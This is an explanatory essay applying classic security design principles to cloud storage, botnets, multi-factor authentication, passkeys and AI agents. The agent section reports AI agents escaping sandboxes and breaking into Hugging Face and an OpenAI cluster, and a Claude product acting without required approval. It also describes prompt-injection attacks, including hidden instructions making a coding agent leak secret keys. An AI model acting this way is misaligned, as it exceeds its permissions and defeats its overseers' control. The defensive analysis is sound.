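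According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, storage folders in Amazon's S3 service, called buckets, have always been private by default, despite S3's reputation for having shipped open. Customers exposed their data by changing the settings, sometimes without realising what the change would do.

In 2018 Amazon added a second safeguard, a setting called Block Public Access, which rejects any attempt to make a bucket public. On 5 April 2023 Amazon began turning this on for all new buckets, and AWS (2023) announced on 28 April that the change had reached every region. Buckets created by hand on Amazon's website already had the setting, so the change mainly affected buckets created by customers' own programs.

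A customer who wants to publish a file must now remove the block, which requires a separate permission, and then grant public access, so one careless setting can no longer expose a file. Older buckets kept their existing settings, and neither announcement gives the number of leaks before or after the change. The new default would not have prevented the Capital One breach, because the firewall's role already had permission to read the bank's private buckets.

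### Sixty-two factory logins

In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders. Whoever controlled it could make all the infected devices send traffic to one target until the target stopped working.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed how it spread:

1. An infected device tried internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old system for typing commands over a network.
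2. When it found one, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings, such as the password "1111" for a Xerox printer.
3. If a login worked, it reported the address and password to a server run by the attackers.
4. A separate program then logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device began searching too.

If each login on the list was equally likely to come up, a device that used one of them had roughly a one in six chance of being broken into at each attempt. Those odds were enough for Mirai to spread because infected devices searched constantly for new targets. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices then held steady at between 200,000 and 300,000. Restarting a device removed the infection but didn't change the password, so Mirai could infect it again.

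The makers of these devices left the login service open to the whole internet and protected it with a password that anyone could look up. The devices did check passwords, so complete mediation did not fail.

On 21 September 2016 Mirai hit security journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. A month later it disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and hit Dyn's other customers by accident. Most of the people who suffered had not bought the cameras. About half of Mirai's targets were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infected devices.

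Better passwords would not have stopped every Mirai infection. The botnet briefly reached 600,000 devices in late November because a new version exploited a flaw in routers and needed no password. Antonakakis and colleagues called random factory passwords only a first step, and recommended that devices also keep their network services closed by default. Infections had fallen to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017. The steepest falls were in a few networks, including one in Colombia that lost 98.5% of its infections, so internet providers probably deserve more of the credit than manufacturers.

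### Making the seller responsible

If open defaults mainly hurt strangers, neither sellers nor buyers have much reason to fix them, which is an argument for regulation. Britain has banned the kind of password that Mirai used. Since 29 April 2024, a company that sells internet-connected consumer devices there must give each device its own password or have the owner set one, and it can't number the passwords in sequence. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The ban would have blocked Mirai's original method but not the router attack, and it does not require manufacturers to close unused network services.

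The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but its main requirements are not yet in force. It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a network. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* reproduces the rule on defaults, which requires products to have a "secure by default configuration" and to let owners reset them to their original state. The only exception is for products tailor-made for a business customer that agrees to other terms. The rule applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), so insecure older devices may stay in homes for years.

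As of December 2026, manufacturers already have a duty to report problems. Since 11 September, they have had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, or that a severe security incident has occurred. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. The duty also covers older products. Having to report each attack may give manufacturers a reason to choose safer defaults, but it doesn't oblige them to.

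The United States chose a voluntary pledge. In May 2024 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency persuaded 68 software companies to sign up to seven "secure by design" goals, including fewer default passwords, and more than 200 had signed by the end of the year. Each promised to show measurable progress within a year of signing. The first group's deadline was May 2025, a month after two of the officials who had led the programme resigned. The agency can't penalise companies that fall short. The pledge is aimed at business software and cloud services, so it does not cover home cameras.

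### Locks that people remove, and doors that must open

A locked default stops protecting people once someone switches it off. *How to Restore the Ability to Make Files Public*, a guide from the maker of S3 Browser, explains how to do this for Amazon storage. Office users can tick the "Unblock" box for a document, and a criminal can send them instructions along with it. An administrator tired of complaints might go further and mark a whole website as trusted. Microsoft warns that this also relaxes restrictions unrelated to Office, which could leave the administrator's company more exposed than before.

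This is a good argument against defaults that block too much ordinary work, but a weaker one for shipping products open, because people who never change the settings still benefit from a closed default. Before 2004, Windows shipped with its firewall off, so users who could not find it went without it.

Refusing access is sometimes dangerous. If the Windows firewall service failed to start, its strict start-up rules stayed in force and blocked every incoming connection. This kept out worms, but also any administrator trying to repair the computer remotely, who then had to go to the machine in person. The delay would be a nuisance in an office and could be far worse in a system that controls a chemical plant.

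Smith's example of a fail-safe default is the back door of a shop. It stays locked against thieves, but a "panic lock" lets people inside push it open in an emergency. This works because the thieves and the people escaping are on opposite sides of the door. A door that stayed locked to everyone would be secure but could kill people in a fire. Smith notes that the 1975 term "fail-safe defaults" suits safety systems as well as access control, whereas the newer phrase "deny by default" covers only access.

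A hospital's computer may be unable to distinguish a doctor who urgently needs a patient's record from a curious colleague. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a denial of access in an emergency, and record who did it so that someone can later ask why.

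## From two-person control to multi-factor authentication: separation of privilege

A doctor who overrides a hospital's access rules acts alone, and any review happens afterward. That review is too late if the decision can't be reversed, so some systems require a second person to agree beforehand. The extreme case is the rule that two people must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. Saltzer and Schroeder cited this rule alongside the bank's safe-deposit box.

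Blaze's *Notes from the No Lone Zone* describes how the rule worked at the launch sites for Titan II missiles, which the US Air Force kept on alert from 1963 to 1984. The launch keys and codes were in a safe with a combination lock and two padlocks, one belonging to each of the two launch officers. To fire the missile, the officers then had to operate two switches ten feet apart at the same time.

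None of this hardware was strong. The padlocks were ordinary and could be forced with small tools. Blaze, a computer scientist, thinks a lone intruder could have unscrewed the panels behind the switches and bypassed the switches with a short piece of wire. The Air Force relied more on a rule against being alone in most of the site, so an officer who tried to break a colleague's padlock would have had a witness. The safe would not have stopped two officers who agreed to launch, because it held everything they needed.

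### Why the keys have to be independent

Suppose thieves steal any given key in one case out of 100. If a lock needs two keys and the thefts are independent, thieves get both in 1/100 × 1/100, or one case out of 10,000. If the owner carries both keys on one ring, thieves get both in one case out of 100, so the second key adds no protection.

Even a partial connection between the keys removes most of the benefit. If a fifth of the thieves who steal one key can also get the other, the lock fails in one case in 500 (1/100 × 1/5), twenty times as often as with independent keys. The protection therefore depends on how easily someone with one key can get the other.

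A lock that needs two keys also shuts out its owner more often. If each key is missing 1% of the time, at least one will be missing almost 2% of the time. The Air Force could accept little of this risk, since the missiles had to be ready within minutes of an order.

People can fail to be independent too. Titan crews trained together and shared shifts and time off for months or years, and Blaze finds it plausible that such close colleagues would give in to the same temptations or make the same mistakes. Many organisations that require two people rotate their staff or assign jobs at the last minute, so nobody can plan a theft with a known partner. The Air Force kept its crews together, presumably because it preferred people who worked well as a team.

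### Two people, or one person with two proofs

Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a database that could change only if a committee agreed. The permission would belong to an identity that no member could use alone. Businesses now apply the same idea when they require a second signature on large payments. Software teams apply it through code review, which requires another programmer to approve a change before it goes into the product. A company can also divide the secret key that signs its software updates among five employees, so that signing takes at least three of them.

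These arrangements give the keys to different people, but they fail if the second person approves without looking or if one administrator can switch the requirement off. Smith found that separation of privilege sometimes becomes "segregation of duties", and his textbook replaces it with "separation of duty", which divides a critical task among individuals or organisations.

The 1975 principle is broader than two-person control because one person may meet both conditions for access. Multi-factor authentication, for example, requires at least two kinds of proof from the same user: something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone), or is (such as a fingerprint).

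Saltzer and Schroeder wanted two keys so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust would be enough to compromise protected information. Multi-factor authentication protects against many accidents, since somebody who finds a lost phone still lacks the password. It does not protect against a breach of trust by the user, because a dishonest employee holds both factors, and only a second person can prevent the misuse. Deception is the difficult case, because a swindler who fools the user may get both factors at once.

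### What a second factor stops

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft tried to measure the benefit of multi-factor authentication for business accounts there. Specialists examined the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and judged which ones an intruder had entered. Of those, 1,525 had multi-factor authentication and 15,195 did not.

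The specialists never learn of most break-ins, so the researchers used a method that epidemiologists apply to drug use, which people also under-report. They drew random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of all break-ins the specialists had found, then scaled up the counts. They estimated that intruders had entered 0.0079% of the accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of those without, a 99.22% reduction in risk.

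The estimate depends heavily on scaling. The specialists found about ten times as many break-ins on accounts without the second factor as on accounts with it. To estimate the totals for all accounts, the researchers multiplied the count without it by about 466 and the count with it by about 39, which raised the ratio to 119. Organisations that turn on multi-factor authentication may also be more careful in other ways, which would make it look more effective than it is.

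A smaller test in the same study avoids both problems. Meyer and colleagues looked at 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. The second factor stopped 98.56% of these attacks, so attackers who already had one key, the password, got past the other only about once in seventy attempts. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's phone app.

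Attackers who target a particular victim succeed more often. In a 2019 study of consumer accounts by Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues at Google, cited by Meyer and colleagues, extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing (mass messages that lure people to fake websites), but only 76% of targeted attacks. The factors are much less independent when an attacker pursues one person.

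Many accounts still had no second factor. In April 2024, criminals began logging in to the accounts of companies that kept their data with Snowflake, a cloud database provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that a valid username and password were enough. The criminals stole data, offered it for sale and tried to extort many of the victims. The Hacker News' *Snowflake Breach Exposes 165 Customers' Data in Ongoing Extortion Campaign* describes the 165 customers as potentially exposed, and Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among those affected.

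Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, found no sign that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. It traced every incident it handled to customers' stolen credentials, SecurityWeek reported. Malware on other computers had collected most of these credentials, some as early as 2020. A second factor would probably have stopped most of the logins, because the criminals were using old stolen passwords rather than deceiving anyone.

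### One deception, two factors

Saltzer and Schroeder described a form of phishing in 1975, before the web existed. An intruder diverts a user's terminal to another computer, which behaves like the real system until the user has typed a password, then displays an unsurprising error message and disconnects. They warned that a physical key or magnetic card would not help, since the terminal turns it into a stream of bits that the false computer can also collect.

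The same trick defeats a password combined with a code from a phone. A fake website asks the user for both and passes them to the real site within seconds, before the code expires. Both factors are genuine, and the real site checks them correctly.

Attackers can also register a factor of their own. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes extortion groups that tricked people by telephone into visiting fake login pages with their employer's branding. The groups captured the passwords and then registered their own devices as an approved second factor, so they could keep logging in without deceiving anyone again. A bank would defeat the purpose of its safe-deposit boxes in the same way if it cut a new copy of a customer's key for anyone who telephoned.

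Many services send a login request to the user's phone, which the user taps to approve. An attacker who has the password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the user approves one to make them stop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets login rules for federal agencies, calls this "authentication fatigue". NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) no longer allow a method in which the user compares the numbers shown on two devices and taps to approve, because people approved without comparing. The user must now transfer the number from one device to the other, for example by typing it. Picking it from a short list is not enough, since a user who sees three numbers would guess correctly a third of the time.

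### Keys that users can't hand over

A passkey removes the user's chance to make this mistake. Logging in with one works as follows:

1. When the user sets up a passkey for a website, the user's device creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends the device a new random number.
3. The browser supplies the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that address.
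4. The user unlocks the key with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan. The device signs the number with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

On a fake site, the device finds no key for the address, so it signs nothing, however convincing the page looks. The user can't read out the private key to a caller either. Someone who breaks into the real site gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

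The 1975 tutorial describes a forerunner of this scheme, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to Horst Feistel. The user and the computer each held a copy of a secret key and used it to encrypt their messages, so the key was never sent. If the decrypted messages made sense, that confirmed each side's identity to the other. But the computer had to store every user's secret key, a risk that passkeys avoid.

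A passkey still requires two conditions, the device and whatever unlocks it, so a thief needs more than the phone. It resists phishing because the key is tied to the site's address. A third or fourth factor that the user could type into a fake site would not provide that protection. Passkeys therefore meet the 1975 aim that no single deception should be enough to compromise a system better than most pairs of factors do, but they place no new limits on a dishonest employee.

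Passkeys also give attackers new ways in. Many people's devices sync passkeys through a cloud account, so losing a phone doesn't lock them out, but the account becomes another target. NIST therefore prohibits such syncing at its highest security level. Employers also need a recovery procedure for staff who lose a passkey, and a caller may trick the help desk into using it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, surveyed organisations for *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026). Of those confident about recovery, 40% relied partly on a manager or colleague to confirm the person's identity, thereby using two-person control to support a login method designed for one person.

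No login method protects the session that follows. After login, the site gives the browser a temporary secret that stands in for all the factors, and anyone who steals it can use the account until it expires. NIST recommends a limit of 24 hours on sessions for accounts that need two factors, and requires a limit of 12 hours at its highest level. Because the secret is a remembered result of an earlier check, it carries the risk that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in all such shortcuts.

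### Many passkeys, fewer passkey logins

Far more people have a passkey than routinely use one. The FIDO Alliance counted 5 billion passkeys in use by May 2026, and 75% of the 11,000 consumers it surveyed said they had enabled at least one. The alliance's login figures for October 2025, published through Business Wire, came from companies such as Amazon, Google and TikTok that had offered passkeys for one to three years. About 36% of their accounts had a passkey, and 26% of logins used one.

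A year later, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reported data from Dashlane, which sells a password manager. Passkeys accounted for 28% of Dashlane users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the shares among the general public may be lower.

Workplaces are no further ahead. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 30% of organisations said their employees mainly used passkeys, while 57% still relied mainly on a password, with or without a code or phone approval. Ignorance can't fully explain this. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by two companies that sell login products, in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

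Most sites that accept a passkey also accept a password, so an intruder can attack whichever is easier, whereas requiring both would make the job harder. A user with a passkey can still be phished until the site turns the password off. Few sites have done so, though the company that runs Yahoo Japan has set a deadline of spring 2027 for its users to switch.

### Password rules that people could not follow

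Saltzer and Schroeder already knew why passwords were weak. In a study of about 300 user-chosen passwords, more than half were either short enough to guess by trying every possibility or based on something like the owner's name or telephone number. Some systems responded by issuing random passwords and changing them frequently. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that users then wrote the passwords down, so the written copies could be stolen instead.

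Employers nevertheless kept demanding frequent password changes for decades. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse used a questionnaire and interviews to study how people coped. Employees who had many passwords and had to keep changing them wrote them down or built each one around a common element. Adams and Sasse concluded that these employees were responding to demands that did not fit the way they worked, and that security departments were wrong to blame carelessness.

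NIST, the US standards agency, advised in 2017 against forcing users to mix different kinds of character or change passwords on a schedule, and its 2025 guidelines prohibit both. They also require sites to reject passwords that are common or known to have leaked. A password used without a second factor must have at least 15 characters. Passwords that long are hard to remember, but sites must let users fill them in with a password manager.

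The Snowflake thefts are the best argument for the old rule that passwords be changed regularly. TechTarget reported that many of the stolen passwords had not been changed since they were stolen, so a yearly change would have made the oldest ones useless. NIST's rule covers this case by instead requiring a change whenever there is evidence that someone else has the password. At least 79.7% of the accounts the criminals used had appeared in earlier leaks, so such evidence existed for most of them, but somebody had to look for it.

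## AI agents: the same principles applied to language models with tools

A passkey can prove that the right person logged in, but not that they chose everything that happens next. This matters when an AI agent acts on their behalf. An agent is a language model, a program trained to read and write text, connected to tools such as functions for searching an inbox, opening a web page or making a payment. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool, reads the result and repeats until the job is finished.

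Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrids of AI models and ordinary software. They find that more flexible agents are generally less secure. Adding a tool or a memory that lasts between sessions makes an agent more useful but also gives attackers another way in.

### Instructions and material in one stream

Protection has often depended on keeping instructions separate from data. Multics hardware would not execute a segment marked as data. Websites later failed to keep the two separate and ran database commands that attackers typed into web forms. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text, so that the text could no longer run as a command.

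A language model receives the user's request and the web page it has just opened as one stream of text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain why the database remedy doesn't work here. English lacks the grammar that separates commands from data in a database language, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

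Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and uses its user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the text.

Developers can train models to resist such text or add filters to detect it, but neither is guaranteed to work. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve such published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. When researchers designed attacks with each defence in mind, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding agent, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, and an attacker can easily send a hundred emails. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a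 hundred attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases, so the model did resist some attacks consistently.

### Booking a trip

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a five-day trip to Paris. A compromised flight-search service adds a note to its results telling the agent to pay the attacker $500, and a hotel service tries to obtain the user's Social Security number. If the model complies with both, the damage depends on the protections around it.

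Under least privilege, the assistant may read that one email, search for flights and hotels, and pay for bookings up to a limit. It has no access to the rest of the inbox. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a permanent assistant keeps the user's personal details and creates a temporary one for each job. The temporary assistant receives only the details that job needs, so it can't reveal the user's Social Security number unless the job requires it. When the job ends, the system discards the temporary assistant, along with any injected instructions it has received.

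Complete mediation requires a check on every tool call. The check has to be outside the model, because an injected instruction could also influence any check the model performs on itself. Such a check is a reference monitor between the model and its tools. It receives the tool's name and the details of the request, such as the amount of a payment and the account that will receive it. It doesn't receive the reason for the payment, but it can refuse the request if the account doesn't belong to the airline or the hotel.

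Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, so a check on their tools would show only that the agent had clicked somewhere on the screen. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Those messages make it easier to distinguish a payment from a search.

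Fail-safe defaults cover the tools nobody thought about. If the assistant can also forward email and no rule mentions forwarding, the check refuses it.

Separation of privilege could mean that a payment requires both a rule that permits it and the user's confirmation. These conditions are independent only if the user sees the real amount and recipient, taken directly from the payment request. If the model writes the description, a hijacked model could describe the $500 payment as a hotel deposit. Approval from a second model that reads the same flight results is also a weak second condition, because the same note might deceive both models.

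### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and other institutions, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it. The researchers examined eleven attacks on real products and listed the principles each one violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
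|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 |

These counts are approximate because the researchers' table omits a few violations that appear in the descriptions of individual attacks. The researchers also chose the cases and diagnosed them afterward, so the list has the same limits as Anderson's evidence from early break-ins.

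Secure information flow limits where information may go after a program has legitimately read it, much like the military rule that Boebert thought capability systems could not enforce. It is not one of the eight principles of 1975, but it matters for agents because they often need to read private material and contact outsiders in the same job.

One of the attacks targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for one that tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to send out secret keys. Listing the commands that could run without approval was consistent with fail-safe defaults, but whoever approved this one had overlooked what else it could do.

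*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also discusses an incident with no outside attacker. During OpenAI's internal training and testing, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software. They also used it to reach the internet, then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes this to failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege. Least common mechanism could be added to that list, because every sandbox depended on the same writable service.

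### Progent restricts the tools

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules and refuses any call that no rule permits. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first rules, which permit only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that permit this. A separate program compares the old and new rules logically and finds that the agent would gain permissions, so the change needs approval.
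3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to permit posts only to that name. This narrows the agent's permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the check refuses. The agent posts the summary and finishes.

The injected text might also mislead the model that writes the rules, but adding permission to send email would still need approval.

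Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the agent's ability to do its work. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The tests assumed a careless user who approved every new permission, so the approval step can't explain the low rates. They depended on GPT-4o, which wrote the rules, proposing few dangerous ones. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that a careful user would see few prompts.

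Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open model and found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, made by hand, and did not test stronger ones optimised by computer.

### CaMeL restricts the data

CaMeL instead has a model that sees only the user's request write a short program for the whole job. For the trip, the program might find the email, extract the dates and destination, search for flights and book one. Outside material supplies values for this program but can't add steps to it, so the note in the flight results can't add a payment.

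The note could still corrupt a value, such as the account to pay. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record before using the value in a tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can put secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from.

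CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. However, it required the model to process and produce nearly three times as much text. CaMeL's designers also showed that information could still leak through side channels.

### Safe because nothing works

AgentDojo is an easy test of usefulness for these defences. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. A defence can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan. Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks in which the agent has to adapt its plan and sometimes follow an outsider's instruction, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

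*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model tested. No attacks succeeded either, but an agent that can't complete its tasks is useless. Progent also became much less useful, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools.

*AutoDojo* sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user left open and counts 18 as fully specified. CaMeL failed those 18 too, so vague requests can't fully explain its result. CaMeL also needs extensive rules written for each group of tasks, so some failures may come from missing rules rather than a limit of the design.

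### How agents ask for permission

A system that can't work out the right permissions can ask the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. It identified three common aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and checks that don't depend on an AI model's judgement. None of the systems fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

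Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended either to prompt constantly, which encourages users to approve by habit, or to let an AI model decide with little explanation. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". They found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Once users gave Claude Cowork access to a folder, they could not withdraw it within that session. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

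### Least privilege for a job that changes

A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's job is unknown until the user describes it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745, an entry in a software team's list of problems. The agent needs only to open that entry and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent might find that issue 745 depends on another issue and reasonably decide to read that one too. An attacker's text could also send the agent to another page. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and how far it changes the job.

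One response is to keep least privilege but apply it to each task rather than to the agent as a whole. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government safety institutes, endorsed this approach in a consensus published after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They listed least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. They recommended that an agent have only the capabilities its current task needs, and that any extension require explicit authorisation. They assigned part of the work to the organisations that deploy agents, because a developer can't control permissions on someone else's computers. Several governments now recommend least privilege for agents, but it is not yet an enforceable rule.

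Zhang and colleagues likewise expect the 1975 principles to keep working. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls them "unchanged principles" in a changed setting, but wants checks to cover whole plans and sequences of actions. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and to email a supplier. If it reads the file and then sends the email, it may leak the file, even though each request was permissible by itself.

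Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents. An agent with no access to a payroll file may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. Parisel would therefore count both an agent's own permissions and what it can reach through other agents it influences. This supplements ordinary access control. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of real attacks.

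These positions are closer than they seem. A check can use a record that an agent has read a confidential file to block its later emails, without interpreting the file or the emails. Complete mediation allows checks to depend on earlier actions, and CaMeL already tracks where data came from. Better records can therefore handle much of what seems to require judging meaning.

What counts as sensitive in a rule such as "don't share sensitive information" depends on the circumstances, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal rules can't fully express that kind of judgment. A language model can interpret such a rule, but it makes mistakes that an attacker can search for. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that is right 99% of the time still leaves attackers the other 1% to exploit.

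Even with precise rules, an attacker can still manipulate which of the permitted actions an agent takes. On the Paris trip, a check can confirm that the hotel is real and within budget, but it can't detect whether planted text on a website led the agent to choose that hotel over a better one. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop such attacks, because booking the hotel requires only permissions the job needs.

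## Why the principles outlasted most mechanisms

Designers of AI agents are applying advice that Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for time-sharing systems, although much of that era's machinery is gone. The comparison below sorts the ten cases, from Multics to AI agents, by principle.

| Principle | Early mechanism | Present mechanism | Did designers follow it? | What failed when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
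| Economy of mechanism | Plan to halve the Multics supervisor | seL4, a kernel of about 9,000 lines | Rarely; Linux has passed 40 million lines | Floppy-drive code that hardly anyone used exposed cloud hosts (VENOM) |
| Fail-safe defaults | Multics access control lists | Firewalls that are on from the start | Late, often after an attack | The Blaster worm and the Mirai botnet spread through open defaults |
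| Complete mediation | Multics descriptors, checked at every memory reference | Page permissions; checks on browser renderers and on AI agents' tool calls | In processors, yes; in software, partly | A hijacked renderer in the first Chrome could obtain every site's cookies |
| Open design | Multics source code that users could read | Public ciphers and browser code | Often | An early Wi-Fi encryption standard got too little outside review |
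| Separation of privilege | Two padlocks on a safe of missile codes | A second login factor; code review | Unevenly | Thieves entered Snowflake customers' accounts with passwords alone |
| Least privilege | Unix user IDs; Hydra's capabilities | OpenSSH's split server; CHERI pointers | In some programs, seldom in cloud roles | A firewall's role could read Capital One's credit card applications |
| Least common mechanism | Moving the linker out of the Multics supervisor | A process for each site in Chrome; dedicated cores in clouds | When they could afford to share less | One secret could open every customer's database in Cosmos DB |
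| Psychological acceptability | Multics files whose own lists settled who had access | Photo pickers on phones; passkeys | Unevenly | Three of twelve people testing PGP sent a secret unencrypted |

All eight principles have lasted in the minimal sense that lecturers still teach them, but designers have followed them much less consistently. The best evidence on whether the principles predict security failures comes from pairs of similar systems. OpenSSH users could bypass controls only on the few old systems where their process had to keep root privileges. The attack that stole a key on Google's cloud got nothing from other tenants on Amazon's, where the hypervisor had less access. Windows users who had the firewall on escaped worms that hit users who had it off.

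Those pairs support least privilege and fail-safe defaults. A prediction supports complete mediation, since Chrome's designers described in 2008 the gap behind many flaws reported later. The ten cases include no similar comparison for open design.

### Smith's verdict and the cases since

In 2012 Smith found five of the principles thriving but thought the field had given up on economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. He was choosing principles for a textbook and wanted each one to reflect current practice, so he rated a principle poorly if designers ignored it, no matter how much trouble that caused them.

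His verdict on economy of mechanism has held up. Linux has kept growing, and so has the range of tools that people connect to AI agents. Some designers keep the part that enforces protection small, as Amazon did by having Firecracker emulate only a few devices, but they put it underneath or beside a large system that nobody has simplified.

The verdict on complete mediation looks too harsh. Smith later repeated in *Teaching with Design Principles* that the principle had "proven impractical" in layered networks. That is a good argument about networks, where no one device has enough information to decide. Within one machine, though, a designer can often put the check where the necessary information is. Since Smith's review, designers have extended complete mediation to Chrome and to AI agents' tool calls. Chrome's browser process now tracks which site each renderer belongs to, and a check on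 an agent's tool calls can examine the amount and recipient of a payment.

Smith's main example of poor psychological acceptability was the password. Standards bodies have since dropped some of the password rules that people could not follow, and passkeys leave users nothing to remember. But even where sites offer passkeys, most logins still don't use one. Cloud permissions are arguably harder to understand than anything Smith criticized.

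Two of the five principles that had held up well also look weaker now. Cloud roles routinely have permissions they don't use, so least privilege is invoked more often than it is practiced. Least common mechanism has been followed less since the cloud again put unrelated users on the same machine.

In 2017, Neumann considered all eight principles still relevant, along with two more that the 1975 tutorial had doubted, though he complained that some had acquired "buzzword cult status". His conclusion differs from Smith's less than it seems, because Smith was mostly asking whether people followed the principles, while Neumann was mostly asking whether following them would help.

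### What Saltzer changed in 2009

Saltzer himself revised the list in his textbook with Kaashoek. LibreTexts' *Computer System Design Principles* reproduces the revised list, which has sixteen general principles and six for security. Five of the original eight remain as security principles. Open design and psychological acceptability (renamed "least astonishment") moved to the general list as good advice for any system.

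The sixth security principle, "minimize secrets," was new. Its rationale is that secrets probably won't stay secret for long. They are also a burden to manage. Smith mentions a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that needed dozens of separately managed encryption keys because its managers had added data-separation rules one at a time.

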